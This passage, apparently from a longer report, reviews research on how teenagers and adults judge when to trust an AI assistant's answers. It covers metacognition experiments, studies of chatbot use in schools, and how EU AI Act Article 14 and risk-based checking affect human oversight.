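Most of the people in these experiments were adults, but many people now start using AI assistants at school. McClain, Anderson and colleagues at the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in fall 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Among these teenagers, 64% used chatbots, 54% had used one for schoolwork, and 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. They more often asked for help with researching a topic or solving math problems than with editing their own writing, so they mostly use chatbots where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

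Teens have quickly taken up chatbots for schoolwork. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) gives an earlier Pew figure of 26% for 2024. The earlier survey asked only about ChatGPT, so the rise probably looks steeper than it was.

Suppose Hana, who is 14, gets 12 newtons as the answer to a physics problem, and a chatbot tells her it is 20. To choose between them, she has to judge how likely she is to be right, which takes metacognition. She also has to judge how likely the chatbot is to be right about problems like this one, which takes a reliability map. If she is 80% sure of her answer, she should switch to 20 if the chatbot solves 95% of such problems, but keep 12 if it solves only half. Psychologists have studied how both judgments develop, though mostly without AI.

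### Being confident and knowing when to be

Two other hypothetical pupils, Omar and Lea, each answer 100 two-choice questions and say whether they are sure of each answer. Both get 70 right.

| | Right when sure | Right when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Lea | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

*Metacognitive bias* is how confident someone is on average, whether or not their answers are right. Omar's is higher than Lea's because he is sure more often. *Metacognitive efficiency* is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, given how good they are at the task. Omar's is zero because he is right equally often whether he feels sure or not. If a chatbot disagreed with them, Lea could use her confidence to help decide what to do, but Omar could not.

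Researchers calculate efficiency as meta-d′ divided by d′. The number d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well someone does the task itself, such as telling which of two colors is more common. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfectly self-aware person would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. An efficiency of 1 means that the person's confidence reflects everything that went into the choice, and Lea's is close to 1.

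Dividing by d′ matters when researchers compare age groups. People find it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones when a task is easy for them, so 16-year-olds could seem more self-aware than 8-year-olds just because they are better at the task.

### Disagreeing with a space adviser

*I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice* (Moses‐Payne, Habicht and colleagues, 2021) describes the most relevant experiment on advice, a computer game played by 107 pupils from London schools. Thirty were aged 8 to 9, 41 were 12 to 13 and 36 were 16 to 17. In each round, players saw 68 aliens in two colors for three-quarters of a second and chose the more common color. They then rated their confidence on a slider from "total guess" to "totally certain".

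In half of the 80 main rounds, a "space advisor" then recommended a color, and players could change their answer. The researchers had told them that the advisor would be right most of the time but could make mistakes. Players didn't find out whether they or the advisor had been right.

The game got harder when a player did well and easier after a mistake, which kept every age group close to 70% right. The adviser was also right 70% of the time. In 100 rounds with advice, a typical player would disagree with the adviser in 42, and each would be right in 21 of those. A player who always followed the advice would therefore get 70% right, and so would one who never did. Players could beat 70% only by knowing which of their own answers were less likely to be right.

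Both adolescent groups had better metacognitive efficiency than the children, with almost no difference between the two. The children also followed the adviser more. When the adviser disagreed with them, they changed their answers about as often for misleading advice as for helpful advice. Adolescents were better at taking helpful advice and resisting misleading advice.

Confidence, by contrast, peaked at ages 12 to 13, although this group was no more accurate than the others. Their efficiency was about as good as that of the 16-year-olds, so a 12-year-old who sounds too sure of everything may still have a fair idea of which answers are weakest.

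Moses‐Payne and colleagues argue that adolescents resist bad advice better because they know themselves better. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the age differences. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one effect passes through another, efficiency accounted for 0.06 of the 0.21 effect of age on resisting misleading advice. They call this full mediation because the remaining 0.15 was no longer statistically significant, but that 0.15 is still most of the effect. They describe the analysis as secondary and note that such analyses often need much larger samples.

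The scores for resisting bad advice are also noisy, because each player disagreed with the adviser in only about 17 rounds. The 12- to 13-year-olds did better than the children, but the difference between the children and the oldest group could be due to chance. The study had no adults, so it doesn't show whether 17-year-olds still have something to learn.

The main limitation for the question of mental maps is that the adviser was equally likely to be right in every round, so it had no strong or weak subjects for players to discover. A chatbot does have them, and it may also be much more accurate than the pupil overall. Suppose Hana would get 60 of 100 two-choice questions right and the chatbot would get 90, with their mistakes unrelated. They would disagree on 42 questions, and the chatbot would be right on 36 of those, so Hana should usually accept its answer. To keep the six answers she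 had right, she would have to be very sure of them, or know that the chatbot tends to fail on that kind of question, for example because it has to read a circuit diagram.

### How far the skill grows, and how far it carries

Weil, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence*, tested 28 people aged 11 to 17 and 28 adults aged 19 to 41. Participants saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch that stood out, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone's accuracy at about 71%.

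People's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, with discrimination scores between 60% and 80%. This ability improved with age among the adolescents (a correlation of 0.38) and leveled off in adulthood. Palmer, David and Fleming (2014) found in *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* that it declines over the adult years. Older teenagers may be about as good as they will ever be, at least at judging what they have just seen.

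The two studies of adolescents disagree on the timing. Weil and colleagues found improvement between 11 and 17, while Moses‐Payne and colleagues found no difference between 12- to 13-year-olds and 16- to 17-year-olds. In the Weil study, confidence also rose throughout adolescence instead of peaking at its start. The improvement in that study was a correlation of 0.38 among 28 people, which only just reaches statistical significance, so the safest conclusion is that the ability improves somewhere between about 9 and 17.

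A bigger problem is that counting aliens isn't much like homework. Moses‐Payne and colleagues cite research showing that people who are good at judging their own perception are only slightly more likely, if at all, to be good at judging their own memory. Lea could be good at noticing when she has misjudged a color and still not notice when she has misunderstood photosynthesis. Average confidence seems to carry over more from one task to another, so Omar may be sure of himself in most subjects.

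Different kinds of self-judgment also seem to mature at different ages. Weil and colleagues describe one study in which children judged their learning of paired items poorly at 6 and about as well as possible by 10. In another, adults judged their own reasoning more accurately than 13- to 15-year-olds did. Reasoning is closer than the alien game to what Hana does in physics, so the game may overstate how well 13-year-olds can judge their schoolwork.

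### Choosing whom to believe

Children start learning whom to trust well before adolescence. Psychologists call this *selective trust*, and they usually test it by letting a child choose between informants with different track records. Koenig and Harris found in 2005 that preschoolers mistrust speakers who have been ignorant or inaccurate. Preschoolers are therefore already building a simple expertise directory from experience.

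Young children find it harder to reject a single claim than to choose between two people. Jaswal and colleagues found that young children often believe false statements that contradict what they already know, and resist only when they are very confident. A pupil alone with a chatbot has the harder task, because she has no second informant to compare it with.

Children also rely on superficial signs of quality. In earlier research, they mistrusted web pages with typing errors but not pages with errors of meaning. In *Trust issues* (2025), Brown and Gummerum tested whether this changes in adolescence. They had 375 people aged 11 to 20 read pairs of web pages about science, where one page in each pair contained either typing errors or errors of meaning. They then asked participants new factual questions and noted which page each answer came from.

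Participants aged 16 to 20 were better at avoiding the unreliable page than those aged 11 to 16, and the gap was especially large for errors of meaning. Seeing a prompt about accuracy beforehand made no significant difference. These results are encouraging about older teenagers and a little worrying about younger ones, because nearly all chatbot mistakes are errors of meaning rather than typing errors. Readers can notice errors of meaning only if they know something about the subject, so the older group may have done better because they had learned more science.

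### Teenagers judging a chatbot

The few studies of teenagers using chatbots had less encouraging results than the alien game. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, gave 63 French pupils aged 14 to 15 six science problems to work on with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The pupils rated how useful each answer was, and the researchers separately judged whether it gave a real explanation or only vague or isolated information.

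Pupils approved of 76% of the good answers and 71% of the poor ones, so they barely distinguished between them. They asked only 22 follow-up questions in 378 attempts at a problem. Those who felt they already knew the subject were worse at telling good answers from poor ones. On average, pupils gave a correct and complete explanation for only about half of the problems.

The way the researchers counted approval probably makes the pupils look worse at judging answers than they were. The middle rating on the three-point scale meant that an answer was general or incomplete. A pupil who gave this rating to a vague answer had described it correctly, but the researchers counted the rating as approval. Most of the poor answers were also unhelpful rather than false, so the study provides little evidence about whether pupils would notice a mistake.

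Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, showed 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school eight math puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Half of the solutions were wrong. Students accepted 71% of the right solutions but also 52% of the wrong ones, so they had only some ability to tell the two apart.

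Students who rejected a wrong solution were only slightly better than chance at finding the right one. They picked it from four other answers 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, although the puzzles were meant for pupils about four years younger. Students seem to have often sensed that a solution was wrong without being able to work out the right answer. In real schoolwork they could ask a teacher or look it up, so their doubts would be more useful.

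Some teenagers build a mental map from experience. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 students aged 16 to 19 in Shanghai, 14 of whom had received unsatisfactory answers from chatbots. One had noticed that chatbots sometimes invented references for essays. Another had found that they often gave distorted or made-up answers about less common topics in Chinese literature, history and philosophy. These observations are specific enough for a student to act on, and they fit what adult users say. However, the interviewees had used chatbots a lot, so other students may have less detailed maps.

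Another interviewee said that if she was unsure of a question and had chosen B, but the chatbot answered D, "I'll definitely believe it". The better players did roughly the same with the space adviser, deferring to it when they doubted their own answer. Whether this is wise depends on how often the chatbot is right about that kind of question, which she can't judge from her own uncertainty.

### Whether schools can teach it

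Puppart and Aru also tested whether reading about ChatGPT would help. Some students read a short introduction to it, and others read a longer text that also explained how it works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely. The longer text took about three and a half minutes more to read.

| | Introduction only | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19% | 37% |

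The small drop in overreliance could be due to chance, but the rise in underreliance probably isn't. The students who read the longer text seem to have become more suspicious of all solutions, right or wrong. They accepted right solutions 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points for students who read only the introduction.

Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop taught them why chatbots make mistakes, then had them practice predicting whether a question would get a satisfactory answer, trying it, and revising it if it didn't. Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested an opening question for each problem,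 but left important information out of half the questions.

After using one of the incomplete questions, pupils from the workshop followed up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their final work scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The workshop seems to have changed how pupils responded to problems more than their ability to notice them, since they were not measurably better at telling the incomplete questions from the complete ones. Class timetables decided who attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Even so, following up after a weak answer is a useful habit for someone without a good mental map, because it doesn't require knowing in advance where the chatbot is weak.

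### What the alien game leaves out

These findings support two different views of teenagers. The hopeful view is that they are well equipped to reject bad advice. By 12 or 13 they have a reasonable sense of when they might be wrong, and by their late teens they may judge their own perception as well as adults do. There is also no clear sign that they handle chatbots worse than adults. Ren's college students often accepted wrong recommendations when they had no reflection questions. They did so even more often than the Estonian students, though the tasks were too different to rank the two groups.

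The other view is that teenagers can doubt themselves but lack the knowledge to do it well. Players of the alien game could see all the evidence, if only briefly, but pupils do schoolwork on subjects they haven't yet learned, so they are less able to spot a chatbot's mistakes and their own. The French pupils who thought they knew the subject best judged the answers poorly, which suggests that knowing a little about a subject may increase confidence more than the ability to judge answers.

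It also matters whether students try a problem before seeing the chatbot's answer. Moses‐Payne and colleagues always had players commit to an answer before showing them any advice. If Hana pastes in the physics problem before trying it, she won't have her own answer of 12 newtons to compare with the chatbot's 20, or a sense of how sure she is of it. She also misses a chance to practice judging her own work, which requires making an attempt, estimating how good it is, and checking. Teachers can protect that practice by asking for an attempt first, as the instructors did for one group in the university course with the deliberately weak assistant.

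Teachers may mark homework within a week, so pupils could learn a good deal from their marks about where chatbots fail, if they remember which answers came from the chatbot and look at what went wrong. They can't learn from a single grade for an essay that one of its references was invented.

Pupils seem able to judge when a chatbot is reliable in subjects they know fairly well, and a 16-year-old's judgment there deserves as much credit as an adult's. The chatbot studies suggest that pupils judge less well when the material is new to them. Age matters less than what a pupil already knows and whether she has tried the problem herself.

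### Claims about the long term

No direct evidence supports the common claims that growing up with AI will leave children unable to judge their own work, or that children who grow up with chatbots will naturally learn the chatbots' limits. Abdelghani and colleagues warn of lasting harm to pupils' ability to ask questions and stay alert to bad information, but they observed each pupil for only one session. Clerc and colleagues say that their results don't show durable learning.

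Even the evidence on normal development comes from comparing people of different ages, not from following the same people as they grow up. Moses‐Payne's and Weil's teams did their research before ChatGPT existed, so their results could serve as a rough baseline, but only if someone repeats the tests on teenagers who use chatbots heavily and teenagers who don't.

Most research on metacognition and AI can't establish what adolescents can judge, because it relies on what learners report about themselves. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* (Yi, Chen and Wang, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of people learning a language with AI. Only one measured whether learners judged their own performance accurately. Of the 56 studies published after ChatGPT appeared, 66% relied on self-reports alone. Among the French pupils in the workshop study, scores on a metacognition questionnaire barely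 correlated (0.04) with performance on the science problems, so a pupil who says she checks her work carefully may not be doing so.

A convincing study would follow the same pupils for several years and regularly test them without a chatbot, to see whether they can still tell their good answers from their bad ones in school subjects. It would also test their predictions about the chatbot, as a study of adults would. Pupils who choose to use chatbots a lot probably differ from the rest in other ways, so researchers would ideally assign some schools at random to have pupils attempt problems before asking for help.

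## What happens to oversight when people check the wrong answers

People rarely have time to check everything an assistant gives them, so their mental maps of where it is reliable largely determine which mistakes they catch. Someone with an inaccurate map spends her time checking correct answers and misses the errors in the ones she trusts.

### Twenty checks

The assistant makes 4 errors in 80 routine tasks and 10 in 20 unusual ones, and a user can check 20 of the 100 answers. Suppose for now that she corrects every error in the answers she checks. With an accurate map like Paul's, she checks the 20 unusual answers and leaves 4 errors. If she picks at random, as Marta would, she leaves about 11. If her map is reversed, so that she trusts the unusual answers and checks 20 routine ones, she corrects about 1 error and leaves 13.

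Using a reversed map is only slightly worse than picking answers at random, because that is already a poor way to find errors. A person with an accurate map corrects 10 errors in 20 checks. To correct as many, a person who picks at random would need about 71 checks, and a person with a reversed map would need 92.

People can form a reversed map by assuming that an assistant finds the same tasks hard that they do. Someone who has an assistant solve equations and count coffee mugs in photographs may check only the equations, because she would find those harder herself.

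Checking doesn't always work, either. If she notices only half of the errors in the answers she checks, she ends up with 9 errors instead of 4, even with an accurate map. People also sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. The last column of this table assumes that she notices half the errors and wrongly changes one in ten of the right answers she checks.

| Errors left (14 with no checking) | Catches every error | Catches half | Catches half, spoils some right answers |
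|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Random checks | 11.2 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| Reversed map | 13 | 13.5 | 15.4 |

In the last column, only the person with the accurate map does better than someone who checks nothing. The others check so many right answers that they introduce more errors than they fix.

Errors in unusual tasks may also be harder to catch, since users tend to know less about those tasks. A user following the accurate map still finds more errors, unless that user is over ten times as likely to catch a routine error as an unusual one. The baker might come close to that. She would see at once that a letter named the wrong supplier, but she could reread an answer with a wrong tax threshold many times without noticing the error, so she has to check the figure by looking it up.

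### Consultants and a wrong recommendation

Skilled people can miss an assistant's error even when they have everything they need to catch it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April that year. The model was nearly three years old when the study came out in a journal, so the results are weak evidence of what current assistants can do, but they are more useful as evidence of what people do when an assistant is wrong.

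In one half of the experiment, 373 consultants advised a company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed and pretested the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant gave it only the instructions and the material.

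| | Right recommendation | Minutes spent | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a lesson in using it | 60.0% | 26 | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, about one consultant in five gave a wrong recommendation but would probably have given the right one without AI. The task was within their ability, since the firm uses similar cases to select job applicants. The consultants with AI also finished sooner, which fits the idea that they checked less, though AI may have saved them writing time instead.

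The lesson used videos and documents to teach effective ways to prompt GPT-4. In the other half of the experiment, 385 consultants developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 was good at, and the same kind of lesson slightly improved the quality of their work. On the brand task, the lesson seems to have made performance worse, although the gap between 70.6% and 60% could be due to chance. People can evidently get better at using an assistant without learning to notice where it fails.

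Graders who didn't know the right answer rated each recommendation for coherence, meaning how clear and persuasive it was. They rated recommendations written with AI more highly than those written without it, even among wrong recommendations. A manager who can't redo the analysis, and so goes by how well a junior colleague argues, would therefore be more likely to approve a mistake if AI had helped to write it.

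The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary consulting, because the researchers chose a task on which GPT-4 would fail. Nor did they report asking the consultants beforehand where they expected it to be reliable. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied on AI too much. A mistaken map is a likely reason, but some consultants may have had doubts and decided that the answer was good enough for an experiment. (The firm did reward good performance, which makes this less likely.)

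### Checking less where they trust more

People who are more confident in AI also tend to say they check it less in their ordinary work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used AI for a task. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), respondents used AI at least once a week and thought critically mainly to ensure the quality of their work, for example by verifying the AI's output.

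People with accurate maps would also show this pattern, so it doesn't prove that AI makes people careless. Paul is more confident in the assistant on routine tasks, and he is right to check those less. A survey of people's own accounts can't show whether confidence like his is justified. It does support the assumption behind the calculation about 20 checks, that people decide what to check based on what they believe about the assistant. If those beliefs are wrong, they will tend to check the wrong answers.

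### Knowing how it works and missing its mistakes

One remedy is to explain to people how an assistant works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing tools. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a job cover letter with an assistant that suggested how to continue a sentence. The assistant ran on an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and the researchers had it put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

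Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. A short quiz confirmed that the longer video improved people's understanding, but those who watched it wrote letters with more mistakes. The difference was moderate. If we drew one letter at random from each group, the one from the longer-video group would have the higher rate of mistakes about 68% of the time. This group also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters.

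Rismani and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or gave the assistant instructions. In interviews, participants in both groups said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions. One possible explanation is that learning how the assistant worked made it seem more competent, so people relied on it more. The better-informed group found the assistant easier to use, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

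The main result also warrants caution. Only 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no sign that native language explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but 48 people are too few to rule it out. In an earlier pilot with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction.

The longer video taught people how the assistant worked but not where it failed, so it didn't give them a reliability map. There was little to map, because the mistakes were spread randomly among the suggestions. The experiment is better evidence about the other part of oversight, catching an error when it is in front of you. A confident writer of English could fix these mistakes in seconds, yet some still ended up in finished letters.

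### When colleagues stop asking each other

A colleague may catch a mistake that one person misses, but only if somebody knows to ask that colleague. Suppose Priya is the one person in an office who understands networks, and her coworkers start taking their network questions to an assistant. They get quick answers, most of them right, and Priya gets fewer interruptions. After a year, two people who knew about her expertise have left, and the newcomers have had no reason to learn of it. When the assistant gives somebody bad advice about the office firewall, Priya could spot the mistake in a minute, but nobody shows it to her. A worried newcomer who asked one of six colleagues at random would have a one in six chance of choosing her.

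The assistant has removed the conversations that kept the office's expertise directory up to date, although it hasn't reduced what anybody there knows. *When AI Joins the Team!* sets out the theory that a team keeps track of who knows what through repeated exchanges between its members, which may become rarer when people can ask AI. The loss would be hard to notice because everyone would still get answers. It would do the most harm on unusual tasks, where the assistant is weakest and a specialist is most useful.

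The paper's own data suggest the opposite. In a survey of 152 software professionals who used AI tools, those who reported using AI more discerningly also reported consulting their teammates more. Discerning use here means knowing which tasks to give the tool and where one's own expertise exceeds it, which is close to how someone with a good reliability map would describe herself. More consultation was associated with fewer signs that knowledge was confined to a few people.

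Some respondents' comments suggest how this could happen. Several described using AI to research a problem before discussing it with colleagues. A senior developer said AI had made it easier for juniors to divide up work, but "as seniors, we still review everything they do." Another worried about juniors who rely on AI so heavily that they don't know what they have built.

These data can't show whether AI weakens a team's directory. The link between discerning use and consultation was modest, with a standardized coefficient of about 0.25, so one accounts for only 6 or 7% of the variation in the other. The researchers surveyed people only once, and sociable developers may do more of both. Everyone in the sample used AI at least half the time, so there were no teams without it for comparison. The survey measured how thoughtfully people used AI, not how many of their questions now go to AI instead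 of a colleague.

Nobody tested whether the developers' beliefs about each other's knowledge were accurate, and the researchers deliberately left out credibility, which is whether teammates trust each other's knowledge. Teammates can consult each other constantly and still take their questions to the wrong person. Researchers could test for this by asking team members whom they would consult about particular problems, before the team adopts AI and again a year later, and comparing the answers with what each person knows.

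### Rules that assume the overseer knows the limits

Some laws depend on people knowing where an AI system is reliable. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. The baker's use of a general assistant for letters and tax questions wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but a company that uses AI to screen job applicants would need to consider Article 14.

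The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's page, requires a provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do several things, as appropriate and proportionate. They must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor it for unexpected performance, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

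The requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The Commission's updated text shows no change to the wording of Article 14. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028.

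The same amendment weakened the more general duty in Article 4, which used to require companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Companies now have to take measures to help staff develop it. Lawmakers explained that a strict duty wouldn't suit every kind of company and would burden small ones in particular. That seems a fair description of the problem, but Article 14 still depends on overseers who understand a system's limits.

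### The objection that nobody can comply

Critics argue that a law can't create this understanding by demanding it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the requirement to make overseers aware of automation bias would be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company has trained or warned its staff, but not whether they keep the danger in mind while they work. The paper also objects that the Act focuses on providers, while overreliance depends on the system's design and people's working conditions. A recruiter with 200 applications to review by evening may accept the system's ranking even if the provider has described its faults well.

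*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the related difficulty of setting a clear standard for when oversight is "effective". In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, AI governance specialists warn that human oversight isn't a complete safeguard. It works only if the overseer has enough knowledge, training and authority to notice a problem and act on it.

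The experiments partly support the critics. Participants in Rismani and colleagues' experiment knew that the suggestions contained mistakes, but some still left mistakes in their letters. A lesson in using GPT-4 didn't protect the consultants from its mistakes. Even the developer of a general assistant might struggle to write down the limits that an overseer is supposed to understand. Stringham and colleagues looked for mathematical skills on which GPT-4o was weak and found only one, which accounted for about a ninth of its errors.

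But the objection is weaker for the systems that Article 14 mostly concerns. Many of them do one job, which a provider can test thoroughly before describing the results. Intensive-care staff who have worked with the same ventilator for three years can plausibly understand what it does well. The article also requires the provider to *enable* overseers to understand a system, which is easier than guaranteeing that each of them does. This makes the duty possible to meet but perhaps less useful, since a company could comply on paper while its staff still check the wrong answers.

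### Checks that don't depend on the user's map

A better reply is that people can decide what to check without knowing where the system is weak, for example by considering what a mistake would cost. Suppose 10 of the 100 tasks are important, 8 of them routine and 2 unusual. An error in an important task costs $1,000, and an error in any other task costs $20. The user can again check 20 answers, and she catches every error in the answers she checks.

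| What she checks | Expected cost of the remaining errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,652 |
| 20 answers at random | $1,322 |
| The 20 unusual answers | $472 |
| The 10 important answers, then 10 others at random | $224 |
| The 10 important answers, then 10 other unusual ones | $152 |

A user who knows which tasks matter but nothing about the assistant does better here than one who has an accurate map but ignores the stakes. Giving her the map as well saves another $72. This result depends on the large gap between what errors cost in different tasks. If an error in an ordinary task cost $200, the accurate map would be the better guide. Still, people often know much better what a mistake would cost them than how likely the assistant is to make one.

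Article 14 already applies this principle. Its oversight measures have to be in proportion to a system's risks, and for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They must do this whether or not they have any doubts about the match. If each of them catches half of the false matches, and one person's misses have nothing to do with the other's, together they will catch about three-quarters. If they both tend to miss the same ones, perhaps because those faces really are very alike, the second person adds little. (The rule has a large exception, since EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.)

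Organizations can also check a random sample of answers. This is a poor way to catch individual errors, as the calculation about 20 checks showed, but it finds mistakes that nobody suspected. It works better for an organization than for the baker, because staff can pool their results. If 50 employees each check two random answers a week, the company gets 100 checks, or ten for each of ten kinds of task. If the assistant got one kind of task wrong half the time, all ten answers would be correct only about once in a thousand weeks. If it got that kind wrong 5% of the time, all ten would be correct in about 60% of weeks, so the company would need several months of results to judge it well. If an update changes which tasks the assistant gets wrong, the weekly sample will start to show this, even if no employee has noticed the change.

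Somebody outside the company can also test the system and the people who oversee it. Using Rismani and colleagues' method, an examiner could plant known mistakes in an AI system's assessments of job applicants and count how many the recruiters catch. If they catch 3 out of 14, their oversight isn't effective, no matter how much training they have had or how aware of automation bias they say they are. This would also answer part of the complaint about enforcement, because a regulator can measure how many mistakes people catch much more easily than what they are aware of.

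Each of these methods has its own requirements. Someone has to know how serious a mistake would be, which isn't always obvious when a casual question leads to an expensive decision. Checking a sample takes time and requires a reliable way to find the right answer. Independent tests and the corrections for a model's overconfidence apply only to the versions and tasks that somebody has tested. Samples and tests also produce a reliability map, but the organization keeps it, so it doesn't depend on one employee's impressions.

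The baker has no examiners or colleagues to share the checking, but she can decide what to check by how much harm a mistake would do. She should look up the tax threshold because a mistake could mean a fine, and she can send the letter after one reading because a clumsy phrase would do little harm. Both decisions would make sense even if everything she believed about the assistant were wrong.
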